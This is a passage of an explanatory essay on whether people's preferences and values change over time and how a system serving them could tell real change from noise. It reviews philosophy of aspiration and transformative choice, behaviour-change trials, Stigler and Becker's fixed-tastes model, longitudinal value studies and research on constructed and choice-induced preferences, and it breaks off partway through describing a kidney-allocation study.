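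Callard thinks that neither the grade nor the love of music can explain why Jane listens. If the grade were her whole reason, she would be no different from Brad, and if she already loved music, she would hardly need the class or the chocolate. Callard therefore introduces "proleptic" reasons. One side of such a reason appeals to Jane as she is now, and the other reflects the concerns of the person she is trying to become. Jane is embarrassed that grades motivate her and hopes they will stop doing so.

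Jane and Brad might attend the same classes and play the same recordings, so a music service that recommends pieces from their listening history could not tell them apart. To do so, it would have to offer them a good grade without having to listen to the music, which Brad would accept and Jane would refuse. Asking them might not settle it either. Callard observes that people who aspire to something often pretend to enjoy it, even to themselves, so Jane may say she likes a symphony some time before she does.

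Katsafanas accepts that people acquire values on purpose but doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain it. He once hated running, although he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. Throughout every run, he wanted to stop. He set out to enjoy it, and eventually he loved running for its own sake. Running took less effort as he grew fitter, and he discovered new pleasures, such as a sense of control over his own fatigue. He argues that he had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and that these reasons changed and multiplied.

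He also denies that Jane's mixture of motives is unusual. A good athlete wants both to win and to face opponents who might beat him. He needs both motives, since he wouldn't enjoy easily defeating children or playing with stones in his socks, but nobody thinks he must have a special kind of reason. Jane's ignorance isn't unusual either, because people seldom understand their goals completely. She can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it, and Katsafanas thinks this is reason enough to sign up.

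Callard replies that wanting to acquire a desire is different from having one more desire to satisfy. She draws on a view she finds in Aristotle, that even a complete list of a flying arrow's positions leaves out the fact that it is moving. Similarly, a list of what Jane wants at each moment leaves out the fact that she is trying to change what she wants. Katsafanas's own story gives this some support. Had he wanted only fresh air and a clear head, he could have gone for a walk, so his wish to enjoy running itself must have made a difference. But that wish looks like an ordinary second-order preference that he held at the time, which seems enough to explain his case without adding a proleptic reason.

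Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, has a different complaint, that Callard's student never seems to want to listen to any music. He thinks people usually pursue something because they have already had a little of it and enjoyed it. He quotes the classicist Myles Burnyeat, who wrote that a person learns in the full sense that skiing is enjoyable only by trying it and coming to enjoy it. This fits Katsafanas's experience and is useful advice. If Jane already loves one song, she would probably do better to start with that than with a symphony and a box of chocolates.

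### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Jane can listen to a recording before she enrols, and drop the class if she hates it. Some changes can't be tried first or abandoned later. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) discusses people who decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. According to decision theory, they should list the possible outcomes of each choice, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and take the option with the highest total. The numbers can be rough, but Paul argues that these people cannot supply even a rough number for parenthood.

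Paul explains why with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she cannot know what seeing red is like, so she cannot know whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul thinks a person without children is in the same position. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences.

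Having a child often both teaches a person what parenthood is like and changes what she prefers. Someone who now ranks travel and quiet above almost everything may rank them far lower as a parent. So before she has a child, she doesn't know how good parenthood would be by her present standards, or which standards she will later judge it by. Paul concludes that she can't rationally decide for or against having a child on the basis of what parenthood would be like.

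The main objection is that other people can tell her what she needs to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but nobody can describe it. It is surely rational to look. Pettigrew likewise thinks decision theory can handle this sort of ignorance. She can divide "having a child" into several outcomes, such as finding it wonderful or regretting it, and use other people's experience to estimate the chance of each.

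Pettigrew also proposes allowing for changing preferences by combining the values of a person's present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose a woman currently rates parenthood at 3 out of 10 and childless life at 5, and would still rate childless life at 5 later. Studies of people like her suggest an 80% chance that as a parent she would rate parenthood at 9 and a 20% chance that she would rate it at 2, an average of 7.6. Whether parenthood scores higher than childlessness depends on the weights, which the studies don't determine. If her present and future selves count equally, parenthood scores 5.3 and beats childlessness. If her present self has three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 4.15 and loses.

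In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul observes that people seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, but that this isn't a reason to have one. If an experience makes people glad they had it by changing what they care about, their gladness doesn't show that it suits someone who hasn't changed. Adaptive preferences raise the same worry. Paul also objects that Pettigrew, in his weighting, treats a woman's future self as another person. She advises people to choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life and the new self would be like. On this view, a woman who would be happier as a parent can reasonably decide not to become one because she prefers to remain who she is.

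The lobotomy example shows that later contentment isn't enough to justify a change, but contentment can still count for something, and Paul herself says we should pay attention to the research. A lobotomy also damages people's ability to judge how their lives are going, while parenthood generally doesn't. If parents can still remember and compare their lives before and after having children, their reports deserve more weight than Paul's comparison suggests.

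Callard disputes the idea that becoming a parent is a single leap. According to *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of her book, Callard points out that people considering parenthood imagine it, read about it and spend time with children, so they begin to change well before they decide. For smaller changes, Paul's problem hardly arises. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can make a good guess from red and green ones, and the coffee drinker can try plain coffee for a month and go back to sugar if she is miserable.

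### Trials of deliberate change

People who have changed a preference, such as by learning to enjoy running, are more likely to talk about it than people who tried and failed, so anecdotes overrepresent success. Trials avoid this bias by following everyone who tries. Psychologists have run the most thorough trials on personality traits, which are distinct from preferences but related to them. Extraverts typically enjoy company, and people high in openness typically enjoy art and ideas, so a lasting change in a trait should change some preferences too.

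Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional Personality Trait Change*, ran two 16-week studies. People who wanted to increase a trait at the start tended to report increases in that trait and in the daily behaviour that goes with it. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to get help. One form of help made no difference, but training people to make specific plans, of the form "if this happens, I will do that", helped them change.

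People who want and plan to change also have to act on their plans. Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2019), in *You Have to Follow Through*, offered 377 people small weekly tasks suited to the trait they wanted. Over 15 weeks, people who completed more tasks changed more, while accepting a task without completing it brought no such benefit. The researchers did not control how many tasks each person completed, so people who were already changing may have found the tasks easier.

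The largest trial is *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021). It enrolled 1,523 people, who chose a trait to change and used a phone coaching app for three months. Among those who wanted more of a trait, self-ratings rose by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the original group to about its 70th percentile. Those who wanted less reported a fall of 0.58 standard deviations. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

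People who spend three months trying to become more outgoing may be inclined to say they succeeded, so Stieger and colleagues also asked their friends, relatives and partners. These observers reported an increase of 0.35 standard deviations in people who wanted more of a trait, but no reliable change in those who wanted less. Some observers may have known about the goal, and the randomised comparison covers only the first month because the control group then got the app. The trial gives good reason to think that deliberate effort can shift a trait moderately for half a year, but it doesn't show whether people who became more sociable also came to enjoy parties more.

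Trials of food training measure liking itself. In *Training Response Inhibition to Food Is Associated with Weight Loss and Reduced Energy Intake* (2015), Lawrence, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave 83 adults, most of them overweight, four ten-minute sessions of a computer task. Participants had to press a key for some pictures and hold back for others. The training group had to hold back for pictures of fattening snacks, and the control group for pictures of things other than food. Neither the participants nor the researchers who dealt with them knew who was in which group.

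In the following week, the training group's ratings of the snacks' appeal fell relative to the control group's, and the training group also ate less and lost some weight. Both groups reported snacking less often at one and six months, so the training cannot explain that change. The researchers did not measure liking again after the first week, and it may well have recovered. Still, this is a very pure case of indirect control, because people changed how much they liked a food by pressing keys, without having to persuade themselves of anything.

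Repeated tasting is slower and closer to what the coffee drinker would do. In *Increasing Children's Acceptance of Vegetables* (2003), Wardle, Cooke and colleagues randomly assigned 156 families to three groups. Every day for 14 days, parents in one group gave their child a taste of a vegetable the child didn't much like. These children's liking for the vegetable rose more than in the other two groups, where parents got a leaflet or nothing. The trial shows that the method can work, but the parents chose the new preference, so it doesn't show whether adults would stick to the method by themselves.

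### Preferences that resist effort

Attempts to change sexual orientation are a severe test of indirect control, because many people who made them badly wanted to change and kept trying for years. *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), a report by a task force of the American Psychological Association, reviewed 83 studies published between 1960 and 2007. It concluded that such attempts are unlikely to succeed and carry some risk of harm, including depression and suicidal thoughts. In the more rigorous studies, most of them old, people continued to feel attracted to their own sex. Some became less aroused by sexual material of any kind, but they did not reliably become more attracted to the other sex. Treatments that used electric shocks or nausea might well reduce arousal in this general way.

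The task force found that some people changed their behaviour or how they described themselves while their attractions stayed the same. For example, they avoided same-sex relationships or stopped calling themselves gay. An observer who counted only behaviour would have recorded these cases as successes.

Few of the studies were good enough to establish cause and effect, and the task force found no rigorous evaluation of the more recent, gentler methods. *Conversion Therapy* (Jowett, Brady and colleagues, 2021), a later review for the British government, found no robust evidence that these efforts can change sexual orientation and growing evidence linking them to poor mental health. Some people's attractions do shift over a lifetime, so a preference can change even if the person cannot change it on purpose. The wish to be different often came from stigma, so a strong second-order preference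 does not prove that the person would be better off if it were satisfied.

### How much choice people have

Basic tastes are the hardest preferences to change on purpose. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) expects evolved preferences, such as not wanting to be hungry, to change less readily than acquired ones, such as preferring one food to another. The diet trials broadly support this for sweetness in adults, but salt is an exception.

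People have much more say over acquired tastes. Anyone who can tolerate repeated small helpings of a food has a fair chance of coming to like it within weeks or months. The coffee drinker's goal is an acquired taste of this kind, because she wants to enjoy only one drink without sugar.

Someone who gives up sugar in her coffee can change the habit whether or not her liking changes. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How Are Habits Formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day in the same situation for 12 weeks. Among those whose progress followed a clear curve, the new behaviour took a median of 66 days to become nearly as automatic as it would get, ranging from 18 days to an estimated 254. By then she might reach for plain coffee without thinking and still enjoy it less than she used to enjoy sweet coffee.

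The evidence is weaker for interests, such as running or music. It consists mostly of individual stories, along with the personality trials, which suggest that moderate change is realistic for people who make the effort. Change seems most likely for someone who already enjoys part of the activity. She also has to accept that she may come to value it for reasons she could not have given at the start.

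Commitments come closest to giving people direct control over their preferences. Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes choices that change a person through their later effects from choices that change her in the act of choosing. A promise is a natural example of the second kind. Someone who promises to look after a friend's dog immediately gains a reason to go home at six, and she may rank going home above staying out from then on, even if she enjoys it no more than before. Similarly, a new vegetarian can rank lentils above bacon from the day she commits, even if she never stops liking the smell of bacon.

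## Whether stable values lie beneath changing tastes

The strongest defence of looking for stable preferences in behaviour is that people's changing tastes serve deeper preferences that stay the same. A new vegetarian who ranks lentils above bacon, for example, may have always cared about animal suffering and only now learned how farmers raise pigs. A system that had inferred her concern for animals, and not just her fondness for bacon, might have predicted the change. Some of the evidence on food fits this view. An adult can learn to enjoy coffee without sugar while her general liking for sweetness stays the same.

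### A model in which tastes never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed an extreme version of this idea, treating everyone's tastes as alike and fixed for life. They wanted to explain every difference in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, both broadly defined.

Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger her taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that she wants the enjoyment, which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. She builds up this skill, which they call consumption capital, through education and listening. As her skill grows, an hour of music yields more enjoyment, so each unit of enjoyment takes her less time. She then consumes more of it, as she might buy more apples if the price fell.

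A small case shows how this works. A woman has 10 free hours a week to divide between music and everything else. An hour of music gives her S units of enjoyment, where S is her skill, and an hour of anything else gives her one unit. If she spends t hours on music, she gets M = S × t from music and Z = 10 − t from the rest. Her utility function is

U = √M + √Z

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. U is highest when t = 10S/(1 + S). At first her skill is 0.25, so she listens for 2 hours a week. A year of listening raises her skill to 1, and she now listens for 5 hours a week. Her utility function has not changed, although her friends would say that she has come to love music.

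This version leaves out foresight. In the full model, she knows that listening now will make later listening more rewarding, so she treats some of her early hours as an investment. Stigler and Becker use the same reasoning to explain why older people adapt less when the world changes. They have fewer years left to benefit from new skills, so they may have less reason to learn them even if they are as flexible as the young.

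Greater skill need not lead to more listening. If her utility were ln M + ln Z, she would listen for 5 hours whatever her skill, but enjoy them more as her skill grew. In general, her hours are more likely to rise with skill if her demand for musical enjoyment responds strongly to the time needed to produce it. In the model, past heroin use, by contrast, reduces the euphoria that a dose produces. If the user's demand for euphoria responds only weakly to the amount of heroin needed to produce it, she takes more of the drug and gets less euphoria from it, again without any change in taste.

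An observer can't tell from her listening record whether her skill or her taste has changed. Because √M equals √S × √t, raising her skill from 0.25 to 1 affects her hours exactly as if her skill had been 1 all along and the weight she gives to music had doubled. To tell the two apart, someone would have to measure her skill separately, for instance by testing whether she can follow a theme through a symphony. If her hours rose and her ability did not, that would be evidence against the skill explanation.

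Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. A critic in Mises Daily objects that their definitions rule out changes in taste. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. The objection is stronger for ice cream than for music, because it is hard to see what skill she could have gained from eating ice cream. Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their theory gives both groups the same tastes, so the lack of an explanation is a large gap.

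### The case that values themselves change

Ammann argues that values are malleable, using "values" broadly enough to include a love of poetry. She distinguishes three kinds of change. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one, as when Anna gives up meat because she has changed her mind about the moral standing of animals. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who already values courage, comes to value compassion too. In refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara, for example, used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

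Refinement is probably the hardest of these to detect. On a questionnaire, Clara could rate honesty as equally important before and after the refinement, even though she would now refuse to do things she once thought acceptable.

On this account, a change in values is genuine only if it could have gone differently. Clara might instead have decided that white lies were acceptable. If only one outcome had been possible, it would be more accurate to say that a value she already had was unfolding. Someone who obeys a gunman hasn't changed her values either, because she is acting against them.

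Defenders of fixed values can reply that adult values are latent in the child. Ammann imagines a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. If the child's future view is already settled but nobody can tell what it is, the theory of latent values doesn't help anyone predict it. If the view depends on what happens to the child, the child's values are malleable.

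Research on children gives the latent view only limited support. In *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, pupils in their first years of school gave most importance to the welfare of others and least to their own status and success, as adults usually do. But over the four surveys, the importance they gave to status and success fell relative to their other values. And because most children share this order with most adults, it can't be used to predict which child will become the pacifist.

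Ammann's main argument starts from the premise that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people sometimes meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. For example, reliable contraception raised new questions about sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs might do the same for parenthood. She concludes that people can form an attitude to something truly new only by changing their values.

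This conclusion seems too strong, because an old standard can apply to a new thing. A baby tasting mango for the first time already likes sweetness, and that liking covers mangoes. The argument is stronger where existing standards leave the answer open. Two people who care equally about freedom and family could disagree about artificial wombs even if both had understood their own values correctly. When they make up their minds, they refine those values, and they could have refined them differently.

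### Telling an old value from a new one

Ammann describes a rival view, on which every apparent change of values is a change of strategy for satisfying something more fundamental. In her example, someone wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates, and loses interest when she learns that it is empty. The view appeals to people who work with utility functions because, as Ammann notes, under expected utility theory a change in the function itself is irrational or undesirable, so a rational change of mind has to be a change of strategy.

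The box example also suggests a test. If we moved the chocolates to a blue box, the woman's interest should move with them. Similarly, if Anna gave up meat only because she learned that animals suffer on farms, good evidence that a particular farm caused no suffering should make her willing to eat its meat. If she still refused, she would appear to have acquired an objection to eating animals that no longer depends on her original reason. The test isn't conclusive, since she might have had a second reason all along. It would help to record what she cares about beforehand and see whether this predicts which new attitudes she forms, because people who explain a change only afterwards can always find a deep value that fits.

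Pleasure is the easiest stable value to find beneath changing tastes. Ammann describes Garry, who works at poetry until he loves it. Someone could say that he had always wanted pleasure and had found a new source of it. But they could have said the same if he had taken up jazz or given up on both, so the explanation rules nothing out. She adds that explaining tastes this way would make people worse at talking about what they value. Garry's friend Harriet is more likely to encourage him to read poetry by telling him what she finds marvellous in a poem than by calling poetry an effective strategy for seeking pleasure.

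A system couldn't work out whether to put sugar in its user's coffee if its only information was that she valued pleasure. It would also need information on how much pleasure she gets from sweet and plain coffee, which changes if she learns to like it plain. Stigler and Becker's model is more informative because we can measure skill. Even so, a music service with the woman's exact utility function but an outdated skill estimate of 0.25 would keep suggesting 2 hours a week when she wanted 5.

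### What happens to people's values over the years

Broad personal values such as security and achievement fall between a basic value like pleasure and a specific taste like a liking for sugar. Psychologists have followed some people's values for more than 20 years. Many use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that sorts values into four groups. Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) opposes openness to change, and self-transcendence (concern for others) opposes self-enhancement (achievement and power).

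These values could be stable in one sense and not in another. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to each other. A correlation of 1 means that those who cared most about security at the start still care most at the end, and 0 means that the first ranking does not help predict the second. Stability of averages is the degree to which the group's average stays the same. If everyone's concern for security rose by one point, the average would rise but the ranking would not change. If half the group gained a point and half lost one, the average would stay the same but the ranking could change.

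*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys in 12 years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one of peace activists and sympathisers and one drawn from the general population. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 465 high-school students four times. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) gives average figures from earlier research for shorter intervals.

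| Source | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | Earlier studies | 6 weeks | 0.75 |
| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | Earlier studies | 1–2 years | 0.56 |
| Leijen and colleagues | Dutch, 16–84 at start | 1–3 years | 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | 12 years | 0.44 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Students, 15–18 | 3 years | 0.30–0.56 |
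| Smallenbroek and colleagues | German activists, about 28 at start | 3½ years | 0.48–0.69 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | German public, about 21 at start | 2–9 years | 0.32–0.72 |

A correlation of 0.44 is moderate. It means that someone in the upper half of the Dutch group for a given value had roughly a 65% chance of still being there 12 years later, compared with 50% if the results of the two surveys were unrelated.

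Not all of the movement is real change. Few people can have changed their values much in six weeks, so a correlation of 0.75 over that period suggests that people answer these questionnaires somewhat inconsistently. In the Dutch surveys, if the correlation of 0.53 between one survey and the next had reflected only real shifts in values, and those shifts had accumulated, the correlation after six intervals would have been about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. It was 0.44, so most of the movement between surveys must have been noise or temporary swings.

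The apparent stability of people's values is also unlikely to come only from a wish to seem consistent. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's ratings of someone's values were as stable over three years as the person's own, although acquaintances may also be slow to revise their impressions. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 adults for three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable, except for conservation values among women, which became less stable after about age 50.

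Smallenbroek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that values keep developing in adulthood. In both German panels, conservation became more important on average and self-enhancement less. Roughly half of the variation in answers came from the same people answering differently in different years. But people's individual trends over time explained only about 3% to 10% of the variation, so much of the year-to-year change could be noise. The rise in conservation among the general public is also hard to interpret, because the researchers measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy relationship and children. People may well care more about these at 45 than at 21 without growing more attached to tradition.

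Some changes in values reverse. The activists' average for openness to change, on a nine-point scale, fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years and was back at 4.76 by their mid-forties. Comparing only the first and last surveys would have shown no change. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* reports similar swings over much shorter periods. Power and hedonism became more important to the astronauts and then less so, while benevolence became less important and then more so.

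Young adults' values change most. In the Dutch study, the youngest generation came to care more about security and other people's welfare and less about excitement and power, though it included only 106 people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel but kept people who had missed some surveys, which gave them 10,860 adults. They also found that values changed faster at younger ages. Some of this change is predictable. According to *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, people become more focused on themselves in adolescence and less so in adulthood.

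However, differences between age groups may not reflect ageing. Younger Dutch generations cared more about pleasure than older ones, but no generation came to care less about it during the 12 years. A system that compared 25-year-olds with 65-year-olds would wrongly predict that young people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

If a system serves one person, it matters whether that person's own values stay in the same order of importance over time. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, ranging from 0.48 in the youngest generation to 0.64 among the baby boomers. A quarter of people had a correlation below 0.47, and a few had almost reversed their ranking.

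Even 0.61 probably overstates how well the first survey predicts a particular person's later answers. Most people rank kindness high and power low, so even two strangers' rankings will usually look somewhat alike. When Vecchione and colleagues removed what their students' rankings had in common, leaving only how each student differed from the rest, the average correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.45. None of these correlations would show a change like Clara's, who ranks honesty as high as before but means something different by it.

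### Whether people know which preferences will last

An easier approach might be to ask people which of their preferences they expect to keep. "The End of History Illusion", a 2013 paper by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, suggests that people answer this question poorly. In six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, some participants described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered.

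At every age, people predicted that they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. This was true for personality, the importance of ten basic values, and preferences such as a favourite food or kind of music. For values, the gap between predicted and remembered change was smaller among older people.

Critics point out that the study compared different people and did not follow anyone for ten years, so differences between generations could have contributed to the results. The 40-year-olds might also have exaggerated how much they had changed. To guard against this, the researchers checked the personality results against changes that other researchers had measured, and they included favourites because people can remember these more easily than their values.

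The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection on his blog. Someone who rates security at 5 out of 10 may be sure that her rating will move by two points without knowing in which direction, so her best single prediction is still 5. When she later reports a change of two points, she counts in the comparison as having underestimated it, although she expected a change of that size. The questions about favourites don't involve direction, but they have a similar weakness. If everyone correctly sees a 40% chance that her favourite band will change, each person's best yes-or-no answer is "no", and 40% of them will be wrong.

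The study therefore doesn't prove that people think they have stopped changing, but it gives a system reason not to take "I'll always want this" at face value. Ellenberg's objection suggests asking people how likely a change is, not for a single prediction.

### Which level to aim at

Broad values are stable enough to be a rough guide to an adult over a few years, if someone asks about them more than once to average out the noise. They are a worse guide to teenagers and people in their twenties. But a more general preference isn't always more stable. A general liking for sweetness is much narrower than a value such as security, yet six months of a different diet did not detectably shift it.

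A system that aims at broad values mainly loses detail. The coffee drinker may value both health and pleasure highly, which is compatible with two spoonfuls of sugar or none. To choose for her, the system would still have to learn how she trades health against pleasure in her coffee, and that trade-off is the kind of changeable preference it was meant to avoid.

A system that records only people's deepest preferences could miss its own influence on their behaviour. Stigler and Becker hold that advertising changes what people believe, correctly or not, they get from a product, but doesn't change their tastes. If a system persuaded a coffee drinker that sugar would help her concentrate, she would buy more sugar, but a record of her deepest preferences would show no change.

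Broad values are more useful for interpreting a change in behaviour. If the coffee drinker has ranked health near the top of her values for years and then stops taking sugar, she is more likely to have given it up than to have run out, though the system should still check whether she has any left.

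## Telling a changed preference from an unsteady answer

Suppose the system finds the sugar bowl full and asks the coffee drinker directly. In March she says she prefers sugar to honey in her coffee, and in June she says she prefers honey. Her preference may have changed. Or it may have stayed the same while she gave one careless answer, which the noisy-choice rule allows for. Or she may never have compared the two until the system asked, and made up her mind on the spot both times.

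To predict her next cup, a system has to determine which of these happened. If her preference changed, the June answer is the better guide. If she slipped, both answers count equally, and a few more would help. If she had no ranking to report, the system should check how it worded the question, because the wording may have determined her answer.

### Answers made on the spot

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person works it out as she answers, from whatever comes to mind. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain how this happens. Someone pricing a mug asks herself what is good and what is bad about owning it, one question at a time. She answers the first question more fully, and that answer makes it harder to answer the second. The theory explains why people usually want more money for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Sellers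 begin with the reasons for having it, and buyers with the reasons against. When researchers told people to take the questions in the opposite order, the gap shrank or disappeared, which would be odd if people had a price stored in memory.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people were given an arbitrary number, or anchor, sometimes taken from their own social security number, and then valued familiar products and simple experiences. The anchor strongly influenced their first valuations. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) notes that thinking about social security digits gave people very different starting points for what they would pay for a bottle of wine, even though the digits carry no information about wine.

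After the first valuation, people were consistent. In an invented example, a woman with high digits offers £30 for an ordinary wine and £45 for a better one, while a woman with low digits offers £10 and £15. Both offer more for the better wine, so both appear to have settled tastes. Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product did not weaken the pattern. They conclude that demand curves, which economists estimate from what people buy at different prices, need not reflect consumers' true preferences. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until an initial decision and largely fixed after it.

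Getting the same answer when we repeat a question doesn't show that the person had the preference before anyone asked. If we ask the first woman again next week, she may well say £30 again, although a different anchor would have led her to say £10. To find out whether people had the preference beforehand, we would have to give them different anchors at random and see whether those given higher anchors named higher prices.

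In the wine example, the anchor changes how much each woman would pay but not which bottle she prefers. Anchoring of this kind casts more doubt on the strength of a preference than on its direction. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, also by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) cites papers from 2012 and 2014 that dispute the anchoring results.

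In experiments on choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has switched what they chose. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which people picked their favourite jam. The experimenters secretly swapped the jams, and when they asked for reasons, people justified a choice they had not made. Johansson et al. (2013) used pairs of faces to test whether such a swap has later effects. When people saw the same pairs again, they chose the faces they had initially rejected more often than before. They also found those faces more attractive, even when they rated each face by itself at the end.

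One explanation is that people work out what they like partly from what they seem to have chosen, much as they would judge a stranger's tastes from the stranger's choices. Their original preference may have been weak or absent. The trick presumably works best when the options are similar, since few people given salty coffee would defend it as their choice.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

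If people can come to like a face because they wrongly believe they chose it, an ordinary choice might have the same effect. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm devised a test of this. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls, which psychologists call spreading. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. On this account, people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something with good points, so they come to think less of it.

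For half a century, researchers took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that spreading can appear even when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are slightly noisy, so a person who gives two posters the same rating probably likes one of them a little more. Her choice tends to reveal which one, and she is likely to rate that poster higher the second time. She would have been just as likely to do so if she had never had to choose.

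An experiment on four-year-olds illustrates the problem. The children chose between two items they had rated equally, then between the one they had rejected and a third with the same rating. They took the rejected item only 37% of the time, while children who had not made the earlier choice took the corresponding item 53% of the time. It looks as though rejecting an item made the children like it less.

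Chen and Risen point out that three items, A, B and C, can be ranked in six orders. If a child picks A over B and has made no mistake, only three orders remain, A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B, and B is ahead of C only in the first. We should expect about a third of such children to pick B over C even if their preferences never changed, which is close to the observed 37%.

They then ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice, and each chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and the other half chose after both. The chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group. It gained 1.75 places in the second group, although those students had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause the shift. The difference between the groups could easily have arisen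 by chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the poster they picked, which ought to produce more dissonance. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose last, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013), Izuma and Murayama made the same point by simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences, added random noise to their ratings and choices, and still got spreading. Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the design always produces spreading. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that the proof fails in general, though the result holds when the two items start with identical ratings. They still agree that the design is flawed, because a sound one would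 show no change in people whose preferences are fixed.

Later studies corrected the flaw and still found an effect. In one, a screen flashed strings of nonsense for two thousandths of a second, and people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations shown there. Afterwards, they rated the destinations they thought they had chosen more highly than before. Their choices could not have reflected existing preferences, so the rise in ratings needs another explanation.

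Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected experiments and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of studies that used the traditional design. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 corrected studies of 2,191 people and found an average effect of 0.40. With an effect of that size, the average person who had chosen showed more spreading than about 66% of people in a control condition. Enisman and colleagues found no sign that unpublished studies that failed to find the effect could explain this result.

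Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether choosing an option makes people prefer it later, using lotteries with real money at stake, and found no evidence that it does. They first offered people a target lottery beside another that was randomly set to be plainly better or worse, so that taking or refusing the target revealed nothing about their taste for risk. Each person then chose eight times between a target and a new lottery that involved a real trade-off. Across the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had earlier taken the targets chose them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had refused them.

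This need not contradict Enisman and colleagues. People have less to make up on the spot when they judge a lottery with stated odds and prizes than when they judge a poster or a holiday, and nobody feels torn about refusing a plainly worse bet. For tastes, the evidence favours a modest effect, in which choosing something strengthens the preference for it. That effect can't explain why the coffee drinker switched, because if saying "sugar" in March changed her preference at all, it made "honey" in June slightly less likely.

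### The kidney-allocation study

Posters and jam are trivial, and people might be steadier about serious matters. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
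- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney
- hours a week the patient could work afterwards
- obesity
- drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes

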